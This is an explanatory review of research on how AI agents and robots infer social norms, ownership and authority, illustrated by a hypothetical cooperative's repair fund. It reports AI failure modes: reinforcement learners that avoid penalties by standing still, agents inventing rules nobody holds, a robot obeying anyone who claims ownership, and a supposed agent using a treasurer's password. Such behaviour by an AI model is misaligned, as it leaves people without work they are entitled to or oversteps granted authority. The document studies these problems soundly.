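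To test their idea, Tan and Ong asked 200 people in the United States to judge two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey either asks Bailey to return it or stays silent. The other is about dropping paper in the street. Some participants estimated how likely people are to act in certain ways if they have a given desire or if a given norm exists. Tan and Ong fed these estimates into several models and compared the results with the norms and desires that other participants inferred from the actions.

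People combined evidence from several individuals. They thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone violate it, and more likely again after seeing someone else object. The model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do had the highest average correlation with their judgments, at 0.94, but two rival models reached 0.93 and 0.91. In the restaurant story, a model with desires but no norms correlated just as well. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that people infer norms from behavior better than it supports any particular model of how they do it. Many participants were also sure from the start that the norms existed, which made any learning hard to observe. Tan and Ong suggested using unfamiliar settings in future experiments. Li and colleagues have since done something similar for AI agents by generating norms unique to each simulated community,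 which makes it harder for agents to succeed by recalling familiar ones.

### How newcomers learn a community's norms

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turned this idea into a working system for groups of artificial agents. Their starting point is a Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared world, each with its own reward function, and their combined actions determine what happens next. They add norms to it. A norm $\nu$ is a function that looks at an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has violated the norm. Each agent assumes that there is some set of norms that nearly everyone follows nearly all the time, without knowing which norms those are. It also counts violations as a cost:

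$$R_i' = R_i-\sum_{\nu}P_i(\nu)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

$R_i$ is what agent $i$ wants for itself, $P_i(\nu)$ is how strongly it believes that $\nu$ is in force, $C_i(\nu)$ is how much it minds violating $\nu$, and $h$ is its history. An agent that is unsure whether a norm is in force therefore has a weaker reason to follow it.

In Oldenburg and Tan's simulated world, agents gather apples near a river. The apples grow back more slowly if agents strip the orchards or let the river get dirty. Each agent has a marked territory and a visible role as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". From these features, the researchers generated 68 candidate norms, made up of 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. One prohibition bars agents from entering a square that holds an apple in someone else's territory. Each obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, cleaners must clean the river when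 it is more than 30 percent dirty. Agents normally gather apples while obeying the prohibitions they believe in, and switch to fulfilling an obligation when it is triggered.

A learner starts by giving each candidate a probability of 0.05. Whenever another agent acts, it updates each one by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\nu\mid a)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)\,P(\nu)$$

The term $\pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)$ is the probability that the other agent would take action $a$ in state $s$, after history $h$, if it knew of the norm and planned around it. Better actions are again exponentially more likely, so avoiding a more tempting action is stronger evidence of a norm. If nobody broke the rule in the treasurers' three meetings, a learner whose belief in it began at 0.05 would end at 0.97 if the shortcut was worth 5, but at only 0.30 if the two options were equally good. Because Oldenburg and Tan's agents can violate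 norms occasionally, one lapse lowers the learner's belief without reducing it to zero. To keep the calculation manageable, the learner updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one.

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error take millions. It did badly on the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, ending with a confidence of about 0.4 that the duty existed. The farmer often had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples, and the newcomer tended to treat failed deliveries as evidence that there was no such duty.

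The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that nobody held. By the end it had found 83 percent of the true norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it believed in were true. When the others followed just one norm, only 6 percent were true. Some of the errors were near-duplicates of real norms, with a slightly different threshold for how dirty the river was. Others arose because the agents had no chance to do the thing the newcomer thought was forbidden. For example, it decided that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty, but the cleaners had never let it get that dirty. An agent that made the same mistake in the cooperative might conclude that the members may not hand control of the fund to an AI system, merely because they had never had an AI system.

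Oldenburg and Tan then replaced agents that "died" with novices to see whether norms would survive. A prohibition on overharvesting apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even when they lived for 600. The obligations applied to particular roles, and a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also resampled the norms they would follow every ten steps and often abandoned a duty halfway through. The lack of examples would also be a problem in the cooperative, which has only one treasurer at a time, because the rules about that office matter most.

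Finally, three agents started with no established norms. Each tried out norms it thought might exist, and the others took its behavior as evidence that those norms did exist. They converged on shared norms without punishment, but many of these were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. A group of AI agents that learned mainly from each other could presumably also settle on norms that no human holds.

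### A robot that learns who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) is the work closest to learning who may control what, though its setting is blocks on a table. It presents a system with which a two-armed robot called Baxter learns who owns each object and what it may do with other people's things. The system stores general norms, such as "forbid throwing away an object if anyone owns it", along with permissions for particular objects and the probability that each person owns each object. Several people can own the same object. The robot treats anything that no norm forbids as allowed.

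The robot learns mostly from correction. If someone stops it from throwing away a block and says "that's mine", it learns of an ownership claim, a ban on throwing away that block, and possibly a general norm. After several such corrections, it looks for a short rule that covers the forbidden cases but not the allowed ones. If it already knows that it mustn't throw away owned objects, and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, it can also infer that the cup probably belongs to somebody. For new objects, it guesses the owner from their position, their color, and who last handled them.

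Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 blocks and three owners. When it knew who owned what and received the correct permissions for every block, the rules it learned were 99.5 percent accurate. When it received permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and was uncertain about ownership, accuracy fell to 76 percent, compared with 58 percent for a system that assumed everything was allowed. In a more realistic test, the simulated robot had to throw away everything except what the norms protected, and people corrected it as it went. It made about 6 mistakes, whereas a robot that learned nothing would have made 15.

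In a video demonstration, a Baxter robot learns not to throw away the first user's objects. When a second user tells it to throw one away, it refuses. The second user then claims to be the object's only owner and repeats the command, and the robot obeys. That is reasonable for a helper clearing a table, but a financial agent that worked this way would give the repair fund to anyone who said it was theirs. The robot learned which acts ownership forbids, but its designers decided how someone becomes an owner, and they chose to accept a spoken claim. Tan and colleagues left borrowing, and the rights and duties of owners, to future work. Their robot also learns norms only for its own actions, so it could not judge whether the second user had done anything wrong.

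### Treating everything unseen as forbidden

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) chose the opposite default. Their learner watches agents it assumes are well behaved. If the agents always do the same thing in a given situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If they do different things, it treats each as permitted. It treats everything else as forbidden until it has evidence otherwise.

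They tested the learner in a simulated supermarket whose norms included not shoplifting, not bumping into people and not blocking the exit. The task was to find the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had a single "obligatory" action for 278 of the 349 locations that mattered. This left it so few choices that it completed the task almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent needed around 1,500 attempts to become reliable, even though it received a penalty for each violation. On a full shopping trip, such agents could commit more than 50 violations per attempt early in training.

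A second procedure identifies broader obligations by comparing different shopping trips, finding the places they have in common, and recording what changed there. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave.

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one, and that a "forbidden" one may just be inefficient. Their learner doesn't account for temptation, so it can't distinguish paying, which is a norm, from walking the shortest way to the baskets, which is only convenient. Its caution would keep an agent from using the treasurer's password if no well-behaved person had ever used it, but would also stop the agent from accepting control of the fund after a proper vote if that had never happened before. An accident could also leave the learner in a situation that none of the demonstrators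 had been in, where it would have no basis for choosing an action.

### What these methods learn about authority

None of these methods learns power-conferring rules. Scobee and Sastry's learner finds prohibitions, and Scheutz and Little's finds obligations and permissions. Oldenburg and Tan's 68 candidate norms are all prohibitions or obligations. Territories and roles are fixed in their world, and no candidate norm describes how an agent could acquire a neighbor's orchard or become a cleaner. The supermarket learner infers that shoppers must pay before they leave, but not that paying makes the food theirs.

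The consent norm of Kasenberg and colleagues comes closer because the patient's consent changes the robot's duties, as an exercise of authority over the robot would. Temporal logic can express that change, and could similarly describe a vote that puts an agent in charge until a later vote removes it. But the designers told the robot which signals counted as consent, whereas a learner in the cooperative would have to infer what counts as a vote, including the quorum of 20 households.

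Avoidance is a poor guide to such rules. Suppose no treasurer has ever signed a letter handing over the fund. A learner whose model of the world treats such a letter as void would infer nothing from its absence, because there would be no temptation to sign it. A learner whose model treats the letter as effective might conclude that the cooperative forbids it. That would be wrong, since the treasurer may write whatever letters she likes. To avoid this mistake, the learner would need to know what the letter accomplishes. But all of these methods assume that the learner has a model of what actions accomplish before it starts looking for norms. A designer can reasonably supply that model for a bank transfer or a walk across a room. For votes and delegations, supplying it would mean writing down the rules that the learner was supposed to learn.

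## Reading norms from the state of the world

An agent new to the cooperative may have no record of how any treasurer behaved, but it can see that the repair fund is full. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that researchers had been ignoring this kind of evidence. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the robot can learn something about what they want by looking at the result.

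Their main example is a room with a vase in the middle. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now while crossing the room, and if she wanted it broken, she would have broken it. Since it is intact, she has probably been taking care to walk around it.

People tend to leave such wishes out of their instructions because the world already satisfies them. The state of the world is therefore especially useful for learning what not to do, which Shah thought mattered most for avoiding catastrophe. A penalty on large side effects would also protect the vase, but Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that it discourages changes people want. A robot sent for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one,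 because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine.

### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot starts with the current state of the room, $s_0$, and a model of what every action does. It is also given a list of features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases, and an assumption about how many steps Alice has been acting. Her reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the robot must infer the weights, $\theta$. As in most inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that Alice usually picks the better option but sometimes makes mistakes.

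If the robot had a recording of Alice, it could look for the weights that make her recorded actions most likely. Because it has only the final scene, it considers every history that could have ended there and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\xi\ \text{ending in}\ s_0}p(\xi\mid\theta)$$

Here $\xi$ is one possible history. Its probability is the chance that Alice started where the history starts, multiplied by the chance of each action she takes and of each result that follows. RLSP searches for the weights that maximize the sum of these probabilities over the possible histories.

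Suppose Alice crosses the room once, and walking through the vase saves her one point of effort. If she is indifferent to the vase, the usual formula gives a 27 percent chance that she walks around it. If she would lose three points by breaking it, the chance is 88 percent, and if she would gain three points, the chance is 2 percent. An intact vase is about 3.3 times as likely if she minds breaking it as if she is indifferent. After ten such crossings, each a separate choice, an intact vase is more than 100,000 times as likely. The robot learns nothing comparable about the carpet, because the room looks the same whether or not Alice likes walking on it.

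RLSP finds the best weights by starting with a guess and repeatedly improving it. It calculates how probable each history is, given the present room and the current guess. For each history, it also calculates which change to the weights would make that history more likely, as inverse reinforcement learning does with a real demonstration. It then averages these changes, counting the more probable histories more heavily. This average is the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights. If the current guess is that Alice enjoys breaking vases, the vase should be broken, but it is intact in every history that fits the room. The next guess therefore gives broken vases a lower weight. In a small world, the robot can compute the average one time step at a time without listing every history.

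Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for its own task and acts on the total. A tuning parameter sets the balance between the two rewards.

### Where the method beat simpler ones

Shah and colleagues compared a robot using RLSP with three other robots in five small grid worlds. One followed only its task reward. Another was also penalized for any change to the features it first observed. The third was penalized for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The batteries world had two versions, which differed in how much of what Alice wanted was included in the task reward.

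| World | Task reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, complete task reward | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
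| Batteries, incomplete task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train world, the robot penalized for change broke the train immediately, since a moving train keeps changing position. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because no preference about it helped explain the scene. In the apple world, the robot had no task reward. It saw two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.

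The batteries world shows a strength and a weakness of the method. A toy train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery, and one of the two spare batteries is missing. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it delivered the other battery. But it also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because that explained the missing battery almost as well. The same mistake in the cooperative might lead an agent to conclude from a paid roofing bill that the members want to have less money.

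RLSP was also better at learning what to avoid than what to do. When the robot assumed that Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still learned to leave vases alone, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. It got worse at learning that she wanted apples, because picking only two in 100 steps suggests little interest in them.

### The vase that Alice never passed

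In the last of the five worlds, Alice starts in the bottom left corner and walks to a black door. The vase is far from her shortest route, but it stands between the robot and the purple door. RLSP gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walks through the vase.

Alice may have cared about this vase as much as the other one, but she could have broken it only by making a long detour, which she had no reason to make. Suppose that reaching the vase in the earlier example now took six points of effort. The chance that it survives would be 99.8 percent if she is indifferent to breaking it and 99.99 percent if she minds. An intact vase is about equally likely either way, so the robot learns almost nothing from it.

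The two robots with penalties avoided this vase because they never considered what Alice did. RLSP also avoided it when Shah and colleagues didn't tell the robot where Alice had started. In some of the histories the robot considered, she started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there to the black door would have gone through the vase. Not knowing her starting point made the robot safer, but only because it counted some trips she never made as evidence, and it would have protected the vase just as carefully if she had been indifferent to it.

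Leaving something alone is therefore evidence of a norm only if people could have done otherwise. Alice could at least have walked to the distant vase.

### A repair fund that nobody has touched

Imagine a simplified cooperative in which nobody has drawn on the repair fund for ten years. The agent begins with even odds that a norm forbids drawing on it. Suppose that members could reach the money, and would have drawn on it in 30 percent of years if that were permitted and in 1 percent of years if it were forbidden. The chance of ten untouched years is then $0.70^{10}$, or 0.028, if drawing is permitted, and $0.99^{10}$, or 0.904, if it is forbidden. By Bayes' rule:

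$$P(\text{forbidden}\mid\text{untouched})=\frac{0.5\times0.904}{0.5\times0.904+0.5\times0.028}\approx0.97$$

Now suppose nobody could withdraw the money, because the bank would release it only with the signature of a notary who died eleven years ago. The fund would have stayed untouched whatever the norm was, so the probability remains 0.5.

If the agent can't tell which of these situations it is in and thinks them equally likely, its estimate is about 0.65. It should find out who had access to the fund before drawing conclusions from the balance. In the original cooperative, the password in the shared folder gave every board member access, so their restraint is evidence. A resident who has never seen the folder adds no evidence by leaving the fund alone, and neither do people who don't do something only an AI system could do.

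Like the methods that learn from demonstrations, this calculation doesn't show who has authority over the fund. If the members voted next week to put the agent in charge, ten years of restraint would be no reason for it to refuse.

### What the method takes for granted

Shah and colleagues deliberately made unrealistic assumptions to show that the idea could work. One is that the robot already knows how the world works. A robot that knows vases gather dust on their own learns little from a dusty vase, but one that doesn't might infer that Alice likes dust. Similarly, an agent that didn't know a standing order tops up the repair fund every month might take the full balance as proof that nobody spends from it.

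The robot also needs a good list of features. If it could consider any reward function, it could explain the scene perfectly by supposing that Alice wanted exactly this state. A short list prevents that but limits what the robot can learn. An agent whose list includes bank balances but not resolutions could never learn that large payments need a resolution.

RLSP also assumes that one person with fixed preferences produced the state of the world. The cooperative has 40 households, and some of the people who built up the fund may have moved out years ago. The balance would still reflect their caution even if the current members wanted to spend the money. Shah and colleagues suggest modeling several people who pursue different tasks but share preferences about what should stay the same. Those shared preferences would be closer to a norm, much like the shared constraints that Kim and colleagues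 infer from demonstrations. But they would still be preferences, and they wouldn't show whether anyone punishes people who ignore them.

Finally, people care about many things they have never had to arrange. We want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but we didn't put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that we want it. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter more for more capable systems. The cooperative's members have never had to stop anyone from rewriting the bank's own records, so nothing in their building would show how much they would mind.

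### From grid worlds to larger ones

Adding up all possible histories is feasible only in a tiny world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with a sample of histories. One neural network predicts which action came just before a given state, and another predicts the state before that action. The program alternates between them to work backward from the present. It then simulates forward from the earlier states it reached, choosing actions as someone with the currently inferred reward would. It uses the difference between the backward and forward histories to adjust the reward's weights. The program also learns its own features, but it still relies on a simulator supplied by the researchers.

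Lindner and colleagues tested the program on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". From a single snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. A simpler method that just tried to keep the body similar to the snapshot did much worse. But the simpler method was better at running backward, scoring about 12,800 points from ten snapshots, compared with 7,900 for the full program. Sometimes the present state shows what somebody wanted so clearly that reconstructing the past only adds errors. The researchers also found the networks that reconstruct the past hard to train, and in the balancing task they looked back at most ten steps, far fewer than ten years of bookkeeping would require.

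More recent work uses the same kind of evidence without extending this algorithm. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) presents a system that uses a language model to put objects away in a partly arranged room according to the owner's apparent habits. The system allows for objects that have more than one proper place, and it reproduced owners' arrangements better than the other systems tested. Language models already encode roughly how people organize kitchens, which may make up for some of the missing history. But where people keep their mugs is usually a matter of taste, and their neighbors don't punish them for it.

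*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem close to that of the distant vase. A tourist who doesn't know that the city has a metro asks for a route to a museum. She expects to walk past certain landmarks but doesn't mention them because she thinks every route passes them. The method lists the places that the user may believe are unavoidable and checks whether the agent can visit them all on the way to the goal. If the agent can't, it asks the user about them, choosing questions that keep the expected burden of asking low.

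The method suits the cooperative well. The members may never have said that large payments must go through a meeting, because they believe the bank won't pay without one. An agent that found a way to pay without a meeting could still hold one, or ask whether the members care about it. Asking works even when the state of the world offers no evidence, provided the agent realizes that its plan skips something people took for granted.

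Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether 16 AI models would look for such evidence and act on it. They gave the models simple requests in simulated settings where exploring would reveal unstated limits. For example, a request to delete old documents implicitly excludes active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the 205 scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, so the models would probably do better on typical requests. Models released since then may also do better.

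### How people read meaning into objects

People are good at this kind of inference. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews evidence that even young children can look at a dresser with some drawers left open and work out whether someone was searching for something. It divides this ability into noticing that a person was involved, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger) proposes that people infer what someone was thinking by mentally reconstructing the behavior that left the evidence.

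People also arrange objects for others to interpret. A coat on a chair reserves it, and a low rope keeps walkers off the grass, though anyone could move the coat or step over the rope. Lopez-Brau (2023), in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, tested how people interpret objects placed this way that have no agreed meaning. American participants imagined leaving a building by one of two doors, with an object such as a plant or a pile of books near one of them. When the object stood in the doorway, 87.5 percent thought someone wanted them to avoid that door, compared with 60 percent when it stood beside the doorway, which was not significantly different from chance.

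He ran a similar experiment with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. There, 85.7 percent thought an object in the doorway meant they should stay away, compared with 30.1 percent for an object beside the doorway. So Americans are not the only people who make this inference, though the objects were still familiar.

In Lopez-Brau's explanation, the passer-by considers why someone would put an easily moved object there. The object is too small to keep anyone out by force, so it makes sense only as a request from someone who expects others to cooperate. A weak barrier that everybody respects is better evidence of a norm than a strong one, so a learner that reasoned this way could sometimes tell a norm from a physical obstacle, which Scobee and Sastry's method can't do.

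Meanings can also become conventional quickly. After participants had interpreted an object in a doorway and been told they were right, they saw a door with only a picture hanging in it. When the picture showed the same object, 67.5 percent thought they should avoid the door, compared with 44 percent when it showed a different object. An outsider who saw only the picture could not work out its meaning from the trouble it caused. Many signs of office are probably like this. A stamp on the cooperative's minutes is easy to copy and blocks nothing, so an agent would have to learn its meaning from people.

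A person can also understand a request without complying with it. Lopez-Brau's model has a separate number for how much the passer-by wants to do what the other person wants. If the number is zero, the passer-by ignores the request, and if it is negative, the passer-by acts against it.

### Why power is harder to read than a vase

In South Boston, people put chairs in parking spaces they have cleared of snow, and other drivers understand that someone has claimed the space. But the street would look the same if a driver who had cleared nothing put out a chair and others stayed away because that driver was known to slash tires.

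The same is true of property and office in general. Some people hold them by agreement, and others because they or their predecessors took them by force. Imagine two buildings where one family has sole use of the garden. In the first, the residents voted for the arrangement thirty years ago. In the second, the family's grandfather changed the lock and threatened anyone who complained. Both gardens now have the same fence, and the neighbors in both buildings stay out. If the two histories were equally likely to produce this scene, seeing it doesn't change the odds between them.

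RLSP would do worse than remain undecided, because it assumes that a single person arranged everything and so can't represent one resident forcing an arrangement on another. It would treat the neighbors' absence from the garden as part of what the single person wanted. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that many people shape any realistic environment and constrain one another, and they expect such settings to require new algorithms.

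An algorithm that modeled many people would still have trouble judging power by how long it has lasted. Each additional year that a vase stays intact strengthens the evidence that people care about it, because an intact vase gives nobody the means to protect it. But power often helps its holders keep it, since they can hire guards, write the rules and punish people who object. If one family has controlled a garden for thirty years, that may only show that the family is good at keeping control.

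Besides the fence, the agent could look at minutes, deeds, court files and old letters, which are also part of the present state of the world. A record of the vote would distinguish the first building from the second. This is probably the best reply to the objection, and it is a reason to prefer agents that read documents over agents that look only at who has what. But people in power often decide which records to keep. The grandfather could have written minutes for a meeting that never took place, and the people he threatened may have left nothing in writing.

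Another reply is that the agent may not need to know how the family got the garden. If it only has to avoid causing trouble, it can stay out and leave old grievances to the residents. That seems right for an agent deciding whether to take something for itself, since an unjust arrangement doesn't entitle a bookkeeping system to redistribute gardens. It works less well once people want the arrangement to change. In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah warns that a reward inferred this way has a "status quo bias", meaning that it strongly favors the world as the robot found it. He therefore recommends combining it with other evidence of what people want. Without such evidence, the agent would count the unlocked gate as damage even if the members of the second building had voted to reopen the garden.

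## Learning from sanctions, and how well current AI systems do it

A fence around a garden looks the same whether the neighbors agreed to it or fear the family behind it. An agent could learn more by watching how people react when somebody climbs over it. If only the family shouts at the climber, the agent learns little except that the family wants the garden. If neighbors who have no use for the garden also criticize the climber, there is probably a rule against climbing over.

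Sanctions can also separate a rule from a habit. The cooperative's treasurers have always taken large repairs to a general meeting. If cautious treasurers would do this anyway, one more who does it adds little evidence of a rule. Suppose a new treasurer pays a 6,000-euro repair bill without calling a meeting, and everyone finds out. The members might object with a probability of 0.8 if there is a rule, but only 0.05 if the meetings were just a habit. An objection is then 16 times as likely under a rule, so an agent that began with even odds should now be 94 percent sure that there is one. If nobody objects, its estimate should fall to 17 percent. The agent gets this evidence only if somebody breaks the supposed rule.

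### Noticing a sanction and working out what it was for

Not every hostile reaction is evidence of a norm. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay by Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, focuses on third-party punishment, in which people punish an act because their group classifies it as wrong. It distinguishes this from retaliation, in which people hit back according to their own sense of right and wrong. The agent learns something about the treasurer when she stops greeting a member who voted against her, but it may have found a norm when everyone in the building stops greeting the treasurer.

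The essay defines normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behavior that caused them, and adjust one's conduct. An agent can fail at any of these steps. Suppose the cooperative's agent sends out proxy forms with the routine paperwork, and over the next week four members stop answering its emails. It has to recognize their silence as a sanction rather than assume they are on holiday. It then has to work out that they are angry about the proxies, not about the late heating bill it sent the same day, and stop collecting proxies.

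People interpret what a punishment communicates and consider who is punishing. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021) that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same message. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) ran online experiments in which participants read about an authority in an imaginary society punishing someone. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, selfish and biased the authority was, before and after they learned of the punishment. Their prior beliefs affected how much they changed their minds.

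Two reasonable observers can learn different things from the same punishment. If a board fines a resident for photographing its accounts, a member who trusts the board may conclude that photographing accounts is wrong, while one who distrusts it may conclude that the board is hiding something. An AI system that treated every fine as proof of a norm would always draw the trusting member's conclusion.

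### Agents that learned from public punishment

Researchers had already built simple agents that learn from sanctions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) put artificial agents in a simulated field of red, green and blue berries. Berries of a color grow faster the more that color dominates the field, so the group does best if everyone plants the same color. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Agents can punish each other with a "zap" that freezes the target for a while, and a second zap soon afterward costs the target points.

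Each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group would punish the agent in a given scene. The training data include every zap and every time an agent could have zapped another but didn't. An agent earns a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for zapping when it predicts none. This gives the agents a reason to punish whatever the rest of the group punishes.

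Groups of these agents settled on a single color more often than ordinary learning agents, and collected more reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. But they sometimes settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If some agents happened to plant blue early on while others zapped the agents that planted nothing, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as acceptable. In this world, an act was wrong only because the group had punished similar acts before.

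Vinitsky and colleagues also tried variations in a second game, about cleaning up pollution. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier but worse than agents that learned from all sanctions. When the classifiers kept learning throughout, the group's early gains soon disappeared. Vinitsky and colleagues weren't sure why, but one possibility is that once agents stop misbehaving, nobody punishes the misbehavior any more, so the classifiers stop labeling it as wrong and it returns. In their main experiments, they avoided this by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps.

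### How well current models learn an unfamiliar norm

A bookkeeper has to learn how an office works in far fewer than 50 million steps. NormGym, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026, gives a newcomer 200 steps. The newcomer joins a handful of other agents in a simulated café and runs errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a certain door. The community has one hidden norm. When any agent breaks it, everyone can see a red cross on that agent for one step. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer has a chance to see someone else break it.

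NormGym's 50 norms are arbitrary. Researchers call such norms silly rules: enforced rules whose content has no direct effect on anyone's material welfare. Human groups have many silly rules, partly because they help keep enforcement stable. The norms in NormGym fall into four families. Access norms limit where agents may go, procedure norms limit how or when they may move, coordination norms set the shape of a queue, and allocation norms govern who may use a shared resource.

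At every step, the model chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. After 200 steps its guess is final, and the tests begin. Each norm has three tests in the same café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a place the model hasn't seen, such as a bank or a library. In every test, the shortest route would break the norm. A model achieves "joint success" if it finishes both errands without a violation. Each errand earns 10 points and each violation loses 20, so breaking the norm never improves the score.

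The table gives joint success in the familiar café. The human column covers only 25 of the norms.

| Family | Example of a norm | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Procedure | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Coordination | The queue goes one step left, then straight back from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 88% |
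| Allocation | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 67% |
| All | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar places, at 51.3 percent, so what it had learned mostly carried over. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0 percent in the café, and none of the four smaller models exceeded 4 percent. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 95.7 percent on the errands when violations didn't count, so the errands themselves weren't its main obstacle. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent, so it could follow most of these norms but had trouble discovering them.

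Li and colleagues reported only the best human result for each norm, because they wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The human figure therefore doesn't show how well a typical person would do, and the models may be closer to an average newcomer than the table suggests.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly even with a million steps of practice on each norm. The better of two such programs reached 12.7 percent. Both had learned to avoid penalties largely by standing still. They waited on about 55 percent of steps, and in about a fifth of the café tests they waited the whole time. A bookkeeping agent that learned to do the same would avoid misusing the repair fund by not spending it, so the plumber would go unpaid.

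### Models learn mostly from their own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm. Their guesses improved most after they received a red cross themselves, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all after other agents moved without being penalized. Fine-tuning a small model barely changed this. Most human participants reported learning by watching others, or equally from others and from their own mistakes.

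In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves, and none received a red cross. Even one such move without a red cross should have cast serious doubt on the guess, just as a treasurer openly paying a large bill alone, with no objection from anyone, casts doubt on the rule about meetings. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its guess until it received a red cross for one of its own moves.

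The way Li and colleagues set up the models' memory may explain part of this. At each step, a model received a written record of the last ten steps and some earlier ones, but the record noted only the model's own penalties. Another agent's red cross appeared in the picture for one step and was then lost unless the model had mentioned it in its reasoning. A fuller record might have helped, but the 173 moves came at about three per step, so GPT-5.6 Sol almost always had fresh evidence against its guess.

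The models also inferred rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 percent were spurious, and another 29 percent just repeated its instructions. In one run it correctly inferred how the queue bent, but wrongly added a required exit route and several off-limits areas. The newcomer that Oldenburg and Tan built had the same problem, although it learned in a very different way.

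### When the only sanction is silence

A month earlier, Wynn and colleagues had published a test with a much less obvious sanction. A newcomer joins two other AI agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The two agents follow one of 48 invented norms, such as including a light-bulb emoji or using the made-up word "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the two agents share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. If it doesn't, they reply only "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and then takes part more often.

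A newcomer that remembered its last ten discussions almost never learned the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, which is far stronger than the small model used in the other experiments. It answered fewer than 30 percent of the questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory isn't enough and that an agent needs a normative module, a separate component that works out the norm and edits the newcomer's messages to fit it.

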